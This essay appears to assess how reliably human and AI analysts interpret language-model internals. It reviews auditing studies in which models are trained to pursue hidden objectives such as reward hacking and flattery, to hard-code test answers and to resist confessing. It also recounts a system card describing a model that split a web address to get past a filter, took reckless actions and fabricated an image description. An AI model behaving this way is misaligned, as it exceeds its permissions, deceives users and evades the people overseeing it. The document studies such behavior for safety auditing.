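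Another objection is that circuits that look different can do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which the right continuation of "A B C D … A B C" is "D". They extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits for rare words were larger and had different connections. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small models that they had trained to use two separate mechanisms. Makou and colleagues conclude that different-looking circuits are not enough to show that the mechanisms differ.

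Mahale replies that his circuits did not behave alike. When he compared which examples each pair of circuits got right, Cohen's kappa was only 0.015. This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems, because kappa will also be near zero for two circuits that perform at chance, or for two very accurate circuits whose few mistakes fall on different examples. The low kappa shows that the circuits failed on different examples, which doesn't establish that they succeeded by different means. Running Makou's transfer tests on Mahale's circuits would be a better way to find out whether they share a mechanism. Even if they do, a regulator who had received one filing about early layers and another about late layers would still not know where that mechanism was.

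### Showing the reader what survives

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, proposes reporting this kind of variation as uncertainty. Analysts delete an attribution graph's weaker connections to make it readable, and what remains depends on the thresholds they choose. CIRCUS prunes the same graph under several settings and records how often each connection survives:

stability = number of settings that keep the connection / number of settings

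A connection that survives in 7 of 9 settings has a stability of 0.78. Parekh calls a connection core if it survives in every setting, contingent if it survives in at least half but not all, and noise otherwise. The analyst reports the core connections with confidence, lists the contingent ones as possible alternatives, and leaves out the noise.

If each setting deletes more than the last, the core will be whatever the strictest setting keeps, and the others add nothing. Parekh avoided this by using some settings with strict limits on features and loose limits on connections, and others with the reverse.

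On 70 short factual prompts in two small models, the core was about 40 times smaller than the set of all connections that at least one setting kept, but it still carried 80% to 90% of the graph's total influence on average. In a patching experiment on 20 prompts, changing all the features that at least one setting kept moved the output toward a different answer. Changing only the core's features moved it 57% as far, and changing an equal number of random features moved it 20% as far. The procedure added only 5.5% to the computing time, so an analyst has little excuse for reporting a single pruned graph.

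A connection with a stability of 1 may still not be real, because all the settings start from the same prompt, features and graph, and an error in any of these will survive every time. CIRCUS also varies only the pruning thresholds. In Mahale's study, which used a different kind of circuit, fixing the size threshold hardly reduced the flip rate. To report the larger uncertainties, an analyst would also have to count how often a connection survives changes of metric, replacement method and prompt wording.

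### When the name claims more than the test

Even if experts found the same components every time, they would still have to decide what to call them. In a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, removing a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons from the model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. The experiment shows that the group affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the neurons specifically represent The Lion King, as their name suggests.

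Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran similar experiments on smaller models but did not retest those neurons. In one experiment, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But giving those 12 neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because their activity was nearly the same on every question. The model depended on a steady signal from them, and nothing suggested that the signal contained information about any particular city. An analyst who had seen only the first result might reasonably have named them "capital city neurons".

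Yavuz then imitated the Lion King demonstration more closely on three models, patching in activations from a simpler question. The 12 selected neurons changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone, so an analyst who found only one subset would have been wrong to call its neurons the only ones responsible.

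### An agent against the published experts

A language model can now do much of the naming. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of circuits that human researchers had already found and described. The agent examined one component at a time, making an average of 14.2 tool calls for each. It proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments to test them, studied the results and repeated the process until it settled on a description. It could view an attention head's attention pattern, patch activations and translate a component's output into likely next words.

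The researchers treated six published analyses, including two of the indirect-object task, as the correct answers. A second language model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to the closest published one. By this measure the agent did fairly well, though it usually fell short of a perfect match. Designing its own experiments didn't consistently help the agent, since a language model given a fixed set of results did about as well in one pass.

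Haklay and colleagues then examined the disagreements and found that the answer key was sometimes wrong. An earlier study had called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is too often to be chance in texts with many earlier tokens, so the name has some basis. But it describes a tendency as the head's whole function, and the scoring would have penalized an agent for a more accurate description.

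The agent may also have known some of the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data, it listed individual heads by number and their published roles. During the experiment, it hadn't mentioned recognizing the task, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper. To find out whether it was using the evidence, the researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so memory can't explain everything. Below that level, performance barely changed, either because the agent could still detect the pattern or because it was supplying the missing information from memory.

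Matching a published account is weak evidence of skill. An analyst who agrees with an account that is wrong or too broad is still scored as correct, and one who has read the account may only be repeating it, like a fingerprint examiner who verifies a match after hearing the first examiner's answer. An analyst can also succeed by guessing. One of the six analyses sorted 12 components into only two groups, so picking a description at random would be right about half the time. The score also doesn't measure how the analyst reached the answer, which matters a great deal when the next circuit has no published account.

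Haklay and colleagues suggest checking the groups against the model itself. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They scored groupings by whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the published ones between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. Human experts therefore did better than the agent on a test that didn't use their own opinions as the standard. Even if the test shows that two heads belong together, "name mover" may still be the wrong name for them.

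### Grouping the features in an attribution graph

Analysts also make an attribution graph readable by grouping features with related meanings, so that several features about Texas become one node called "Texas". Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave the job to GPT-5 mini, which described each feature and then grouped the descriptions. This cost between a few cents and about 60 cents per graph.

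They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model wrote a description of each group, and a judge used it in two tests. One was to pick out the group's feature from ten feature descriptions, and the other was to find the five texts out of ten that activated a feature in the group:

| Source of the groups | Finding the feature | Finding the texts |
|---|---:|---:|
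| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, using the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, using all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The machine's lead in the first test is hard to interpret. GPT-5 mini grouped features by comparing their written descriptions, and scores on this test are higher for groups whose members have similar descriptions. People may also have considered a feature's position in the graph and what it influenced, which the automated method ignores. The second test is closer to the model's actual activity, and people and GPT-5 mini did almost equally well on it. Neither test measures whether a group works as a unit inside the model.

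Patel and colleagues also tried 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate place (Texas in this example) in 97 of them. It missed two, and the remaining graph had no such feature. This result is less impressive because GPT-5 mini had access to the question, which was enough to identify Texas as the place to look for. But the groups did affect the output, since suppressing them made the right capital less likely and strengthening them made it more likely. On arithmetic problems, where the important groups are less obvious from the question, the labels were too coarse to capture what researchers already knew about the model.

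Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, replaced the judgment with written rules. They recorded how each feature responded to a handful of related prompts, then used fixed thresholds to assign it a role and a group. Anyone can trace an assignment back to the threshold that produced it, so this is much closer to what PCAST called an objective method.

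Birardi and Paulo had one human-annotated graph for comparison, the one about Dallas. The rules placed 458 features in eight groups, while the human annotator had chosen 21 features in five. To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo gave the model a question about a different state, weakened that state's features, strengthened the ones for Texas, and checked whether the answer changed to Austin. The answer changed for 40 of 49 states with the rules' Texas groups and for 38 with the annotator's. Random features never produced the change. That difference is too small to favor either set of groups, but the annotator achieved nearly the same effect with less than a twentieth as many features.

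Success also varied with the subject. The rules' groups redirected 72.8% of swaps between state capitals, the subject the researchers had used to develop the rules, and 77.8% of swaps between book authors. They redirected only 18.9% of swaps between the painters of famous paintings, so the result on capitals would have been a poor guide to how well the same rules worked on paintings.

### Testing agents on circuits with known roles

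Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the problem of doubtful answer keys by using 84 small models whose circuits followed known programs. The programs did tasks such as counting, sorting and flagging spam words. The researchers gave each of the circuits' 163 components one of five roles and a short description. An agent received a circuit and some examples of its inputs and outputs, and had to work out what the components did.

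The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right role for 79% of components. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at describing what a whole circuit did, getting 83% correct. Detailed descriptions of single components were harder, and no agent earned more than 59% of the available credit for them.

In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the stronger models' first guesses nearly always followed from what they had observed. The models had more trouble testing those guesses. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but its code ran without errors only 52% of the time. Claude's code ran without errors 93% of the time, but its experiments more often failed to test everything it had claimed. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores may understate what agents can do now.

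Khan and colleagues also had Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, analyze 31 of the circuits with no prescribed procedure. It described the overall task correctly as often as their structured agent did. But it intervened on the model's activations in only 15 cases, and in four it inferred the answer from the examples without ever loading the model. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the agent investigated the circuit, even when the answer key is reliable. This is partly why courts ask experts to explain how they reached an opinion, and an agent's log of experiments can provide some of that explanation.

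The researchers then moved from the small models to a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. They ran their own experiments to establish reference roles for its ten components, and three people rated the agents' descriptions. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had been the best at describing tasks in the small models, got one right and seven wrong. It often found that a component's activity correlated with the right answer and concluded that the component helped produce it, although disabling the component made little difference.

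## How an analyst's reliability could be established

Scores on published or artificial circuits measure how particular agents performed on particular tasks, but someone relying on an interpretation needs to know whether the analyst who made it is reliable. Long experience is sometimes enough to establish this, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains when it is.

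### When experience produces skill

The two psychologists started with opposing views of expert judgment. Klein had studied fire commanders who could pick a workable plan without comparing options and notice signs that a house was about to collapse. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value. They concluded that experience produces skill only when the situation offers cues that reliably go with the outcome and people can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

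Skilled people may be unable to explain how they reach their judgments. Nurses in one study could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and worked out which signs they were using. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a training program now teaches them to new nurses. Unlike Carlson, the nurses soon found out whether they had been right.

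Misleading feedback can make experience harmful. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Interpretive tasks differ a great deal in the feedback they offer:

| Task | How an analyst could learn of a mistake |
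|---|---|
| Predicting which texts activate a feature | At once, from the feature's recorded activity |
| Predicting what disabling a component will do | At once, by running the experiment |
| Explaining why a model gave a certain answer | By editing the prompt, if the cause is in the prompt |
| Choosing between "deception" and "fiction in which characters lie" | Only if someone assembles texts that separate the two |
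| Concluding that a model has no hidden goal | Perhaps never |

An analyst could become very good at the first two tasks through ordinary practice. Safety claims depend more on the last two, and skill at the first two may not carry over to them. Kahneman and Klein call this kind of uneven skill fractionated expertise. They give the example of auditors, who may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. They add that professionals and outside observers both have trouble seeing where the expertise ends.

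Some of the feedback in interpretability may also mislead. For instance, an analyst who checks labels only against each feature's strongest examples will learn to trust labels that are too narrow. Agreement with others is a poor substitute for known answers. Kim and colleagues use agreement among several explainers as a stand-in for the truth because features don't come with correct explanations, but they warn that the explainers may share biases. An analyst who practiced against such a consensus would learn to predict it even where it was wrong.

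### Searching for planted behavior

Organizers can supply the missing feedback by building the answer into a model. Khan's small models do this with circuits that follow known programs. Researchers do it for hidden goals with auditing games, in which teams search a model for a problem that another team has trained into it.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to secretly pursue a form of reward hacking, which means earning high training scores by exploiting flaws in the grading. Three of four human teams found this objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that the task is possible, but four teams are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If teams succeed independently at the same fixed rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is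 19% to 99%. The same people also can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

Researchers can repeat the game with language models as often as they like. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, gave an agent the same game, with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its activations. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It often failed because it stuck to an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the training-data search were important to the agent's success, so the result doesn't measure interpretability alone. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have raised its score.

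*AuditBench*, published in February 2026, is much broader, with 56 models based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

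With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best addition involved no interpretability. A helper model wrote many varied openings, the tested model continued them as plain text, and success rose to 58.0%. The five interpretability tools did worse on average, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the model learned the behavior | Training against confessing | Average effect of interpretability tools on success |
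|---|---|---:|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 points (33.5% to 34.4%) |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

One bad tool, with an overall success rate of only 22.3%, lowers these averages. It pushed the model's activations in an "honest" direction, which often made the model claim faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in particular cases. For one group of models that were skeptical of AI regulation, SAE features about regulation raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but with three other tools it succeeded in 14 or 15.

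The agents also failed to use good evidence. One planted behavior was to write code that appears to solve an impossible problem but only stores the answers to the tests. The SAE revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agents followed up with generic questions about puzzles and coding. An analyst can therefore fail even with a tool that has passed its own test.

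*AuditBench* has no scores for people, so it doesn't show whether a human expert would have followed up that clue. It is also easier than a real audit in one respect, because an auditor can give ten answers and succeed if one is right, which an expert in court can't do. Every model has a planted behavior, so the benchmark measures how often auditors miss a problem but not how often they would report one in a clean model. An auditor who always reports something is therefore not penalized.

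### Planted and natural behavior

A planted behavior may be unusually easy to find inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that the narrow training used to plant a behavior changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, while a problem that arises in ordinary training might be more diffuse.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability tools on behavior that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 tries, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 tries, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

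The researchers collected many such cases by having an AI agent look for surprising behavior in real conversations and edit the prompts to find out what caused it. They then gave another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior. Sometimes the agent could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations: SAE features with their labels, an "activation oracle" that answers questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a short description.

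None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. The result was the same with agents based on OpenAI and Google models, and it didn't change when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings. The researchers had no obvious reason to want this outcome, since several had helped create the activation oracle or the NLA.

Their explanation is that planted behaviors leave something out of place. In a model trained to keep a secret word, for example, the word shows up in the activations when nothing in the conversation calls for it. The cause of a natural behavior is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior but rarely connected them. The NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

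Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the test let the agent read activations but not change them, and that it covered only causes a prompt edit can reveal. Anyone could find those causes by running the edit, without interpretability. They argue that failing this test is still a bad sign for harder questions that no edit can settle. This is reasonable for explanations of everyday behavior but less clear for hidden goals, because a model with a real secret goal might also have something out of place in its activations, as the secret-word model did. Nobody has a collection of naturally occurring hidden goals to check. A high score on planted cases is therefore evidence of an analyst's reliability only on planted cases, and anyone who extends it to natural ones should explain why the two are alike.

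### A test for analysts

Suppose a developer wants to rely on an analyst who says, from a model's activations, whether the model deceives its users. Organizers who don't work for the developer could train 60 models to deceive users about some topic and give another 60 an equal amount of harmless training. Without the harmless training, the analyst might detect only which models someone had recently trained. The organizers would also add some natural cases and confirm their causes by editing prompts, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

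The analyst knows that some models are clean but not how many. For each model, the analyst first sees the raw passages and activations, then writes down the probability that the model is deceptive and what it is deceptive about. The analyst sees any explanation written by a language model only after recording this answer, and may then revise it. The organizers score both answers. If the second is no better, the explanation didn't help, and if it is worse, the explanation misled the analyst, as happened to one of Kim's experts.

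A rule fixed in advance turns probabilities into verdicts. For example, 80% or more could count as "deceptive", 20% or less as "not deceptive", and anything in between as "inconclusive". As in the handwriting study, the error rate will depend on how the organizers count inconclusive answers, so they should report those answers separately for deceptive and clean models.

Research on AI auditors sometimes discourages inconclusive answers. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a language-model auditor reads a model's answers to a set of questions and looks for a hidden behavior. The auditor may answer that there is none, and the instructions specify what evidence that answer requires. But they also require it to commit to the most likely behavior even when the evidence is weak. This makes sense for measuring how much information the answers contain, but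 an analyst whose opinion will support a safety claim should say when the evidence is inconclusive.

To measure the analyst's consistency, the organizers should present about a dozen of the models twice, some weeks apart and under different names. They also need two comparison groups. The first has the same training as the analyst but sees only the models' conversations, so if it does as well as the analyst, the activations didn't help. The second gets all the evidence but is new to interpretability, so an equal score from that group would mean the analyst's experience didn't help.

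Stated probabilities let the organizers check calibration, meaning whether an analyst who claims to be 90% sure is right about 90% of the time. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people feel sure when the evidence is consistent, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. Twenty similar passages from one feature are that sort of evidence. A common measure is the Brier score:

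Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between an analyst's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. If an analyst claims 90% confidence on 50 cases and gets 35 right, the score is (35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81) / 50, or 0.25. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would also score 0.25. If the analyst had claimed 70% confidence, the score would have been 0.21. Overconfidence alone can therefore make a skilled analyst no more useful than an ignorant one to anyone who takes the stated confidence literally.

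### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the analyst wrongly accuses none of the 60 clean models. If the true rate of false accusations is *p*, the chance of a perfect record on *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a perfect record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 cases this gives an upper bound of 4.9%, so an analyst with a perfect score might still wrongly flag about one clean model in 20. With no errors, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean models. A fingerprint examiner would need the same number of error-free cases. A single error in 60 raises the bound to 7.7%.

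These figures assume that the cases are independent. If the 60 models came in 12 groups of five, with each group sharing a training recipe, an analyst who succeeded on one model in a group would probably succeed on the others. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation of results within it. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 models count as only about 20 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 14%. *AuditBench* has nearly 900 runs for each set of tools, but only 56 models and 14 behaviors, so it provides much weaker evidence about performance on a fifteenth behavior than the number of runs suggests.

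For claims that a model is safe, the miss rate matters most. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal, and an analyst who never makes false accusations looks for one and finds nothing. This is the chance that the goal is there anyway:

| Share of hidden goals the analyst finds | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean report |
|---:|---:|
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 42% | 6.1% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

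The first two rows use the success rates of the single and combined agents in the study by Bricken and colleagues. At either rate, a clean report should hardly change what a careful reader believes, and it should change even less if natural goals would be harder to find than planted ones.

### When the analyst is a language model

When the analyst is a language model, an organizer can quickly test it on 300 cases, repeat each case in a fresh session, and measure consistency without waiting for anyone to forget the first answer. Repetition can also improve results. If each run independently had a 13% chance of finding a hidden goal, ten runs would find it at least once about 75% of the time. But someone would still have to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones, so a test should score the final combined report.

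The results apply to one version of the model, with one set of instructions and tools. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and followed it with Fable 5.1 later the same year. A developer that replaces the model it uses for analysis should run the test again, because the new model is in effect a new analyst. It should also repeat the test when the tools change, since in *AuditBench* the same model's result was 22% with one set of tools and 58% with another.

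Repetition can't reveal errors that every run shares, and two models from the same company may also make the same errors. Karvonen and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their test with models from three companies. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that language models can coordinate to write deceptive labels for features, so agreement between models is even less reassuring if they may be deceptive.

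Language models may also have been trained on the test. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude could recite parts of a published circuit without seeing any data. *AuditBench* is vulnerable to this problem because its models, training data and list of all 14 behaviors are public, and every model has the same fictional name, PRISM-4. An agent that remembered the list could make ten different guesses from it at random and be right 71% of the time (10 in 14), which would beat every tool in the study. The published scores don't have this problem because the agent's model is older than the benchmark, but newer models' scores could be inflated. A test meant to certify analysts needs secret cases, and it needs new ones regularly because running a commercial model on a case usually means sending the case to the company that owns the model.

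### A claim in a 2026 system card

Developers already publish safety claims that depend on this kind of judgment. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 9, 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. The executive summary says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them."

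Much of the procedure behind this claim is documented. During most of the later stages of training, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript. A probe is a simple detector trained to respond to one concept, such as dishonesty, in a model's activations. Software based on Claude sorted the highest-scoring transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying. A Claude-based investigator then used an NLA to examine these and other transcripts of bad behavior, with instructions to look for places where the model's internal activity didn't fit its stated reasoning.

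The card gives two examples of unspoken awareness of misbehavior. In the first, the model had been told not to use the internet directly, and it split a web address into pieces to get past a filter. The NLA's output described this as a trick to bypass the filter. That description adds little to what the behavior already shows, because there is hardly any other reason to write an address that way.

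In the second example, the conversation contained a placeholder where an image should have been, and the model described the missing image in detail. The transcript alone is enough to show that the description was false. But the claim that the model "knowingly" made it up, and so lied rather than made a mistake, depends entirely on the interpretability analysis, in which the NLA repeatedly described the model as fabricating.

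The seven questions drawn from *Kumho* show where this second claim is weak. The task at hand is telling whether a model knew that its own statement was false. NLAs had done well at a different task, finding planted behaviors, but Karvonen and colleagues reported in August that NLAs didn't help to explain natural ones. Anthropic couldn't have known about that result in June.

The NLA produces its descriptions automatically, but an analyst must use skilled judgment to decide whether they amount to awareness. Anthropic gives no rule for how many descriptions must mention fabrication, or at which points in the text. Analysts also get no feedback, because no independent record exists of what a model knew. Anthropic could still have run a partial known-answer test by applying the NLA to transcripts in which the model accurately described a real image, and to others in which it made an honest mistake.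 If "fabricating" appeared often in those transcripts too, the descriptions would not be evidence of lying. Anthropic reports no such comparison for this example.

The comparison would also help distinguish a model that only associates its situation with a concept from one that reasons about the concept or acts on it. Anthropic draws this distinction when it warns that NLAs can hallucinate and that their descriptions alone establish only the association. A conversation with a missing image and a detailed description might well produce an association with fabrication, whether or not the model used that information.

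Other methods give only modest support. On the related question of whether the model thinks it is being tested, Anthropic compared NLA descriptions, probes and the model's own answers to follow-up questions. All three could distinguish tests from real use but agreed only weakly with one another. Bias toward a favorable result is less of a worry, since the claim makes Anthropic's product look worse. However, the investigator had instructions to look for mismatches between thought and speech, and so may have found them too easily.

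Anthropic supported another claim much better, that the model's awareness of being graded affects how it writes. The researchers sampled tokens at random, checked the NLA's results with probes, and then suppressed the directions associated with grading. The model became less likely to flag minor choices as judgment calls or to announce that it was following instructions. As a control, they also suppressed an unrelated direction derived from sentences about a train. They reported that the same measurement failed with SAEs. Anyone challenging this claim would have a written procedure to criticize.

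The clearest fault in the awareness claim is its wording. The body of the card says that Anthropic doesn't treat NLA descriptions as "reliable readouts of the model's internal thoughts", but the summary omits that warning and says the analyses indicate awareness. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was meant to stop this kind of overstatement. The evidence would support a weaker claim, that in some transcripts chosen for bad behavior, descriptions of the model's activations mentioned rule-breaking or fabrication that the model's text didn't disclose.

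The *Kumho* opinion also suggests asking whether an expert would rely on the same conclusion in ordinary work. Anthropic used its own internal readings cautiously. It sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but it never trained the model directly on probe scores. This may reflect concern that such training could teach a model to evade the probe, rather than doubt about the readings. The company also made no changes to training in direct response to its concerns about grader awareness. It gave some weight to internal methods when it judged its own testing. One of four reasons it gave for being fairly confident in its alignment tests was that suppressing the model's thoughts about being tested had only a limited effect on its behavior.

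On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk in the card's summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the report. That day's list of corrections doesn't mention the sentence about awareness. In the later card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" and gave a reason based on behavior, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic seems to have used internal readings mainly as leads to follow up and as one piece of evidence among several. That is a sensible use of them, and the summary could have described them that way.

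### Certifying analysts in an immature field

One objection is that this testing puts the effort in the wrong place. If interpretability has no valid methods, certifying its analysts would be as pointless as licensing astrologers, and it might do harm by giving official approval to opinions that deserve none.

Kahneman and Klein's first condition supports part of this objection. Where no reliable cues exist, nobody can develop skill, however long they practice. Some people will still succeed by luck and mistake it for ability. If 100 people guess their way through a test of ten yes-or-no cases with a pass mark of eight, five or six will pass on average. A certifying body that gave many analysts a single short test would therefore certify some guessers. Using a longer test or retesting everyone who passes would reduce their number.

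A known-answer test doesn't have to assume that the methods are valid. An astrologer would fail one, for example, and so couldn't cite it as grounds for belief. Comparing analysts who use activations with colleagues who see only the conversations also helps to separate the method from the person, which Denbeaux and Risinger accused Carlson of failing to do. If no analyst does better with activations, the method is at fault, or at least nobody has learned to use it. Karvonen and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with AI agents, and the tools failed it. The same design could show that a tool works for one task and not for another, which is more useful than a verdict on the whole field.

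If the cues are real but weak, it may be best to rely less on analysts. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A researcher built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments and tried it on new patients. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because each applied the same weights to the evidence every time. Similarly, an analyst who spots deception slightly better than chance might be most useful as the source of a written rule that others could test and apply without the analyst.

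The objection is strongest where nobody can build realistic cases. A developer would be tempted to present a certificate earned on planted deception as evidence that the analyst can detect natural deception, much as later courts relied on a case with one unusually clear bite mark to admit many unclear ones. The certificate should therefore state the task, the kinds of model and behavior tested, the tools the analyst used, and the error rates with their upper bounds. An analyst who has passed only on planted behaviors in fine-tuned versions of Llama could then testify about those, but would have to admit under questioning that nobody has measured their reliability on other models or behaviors.
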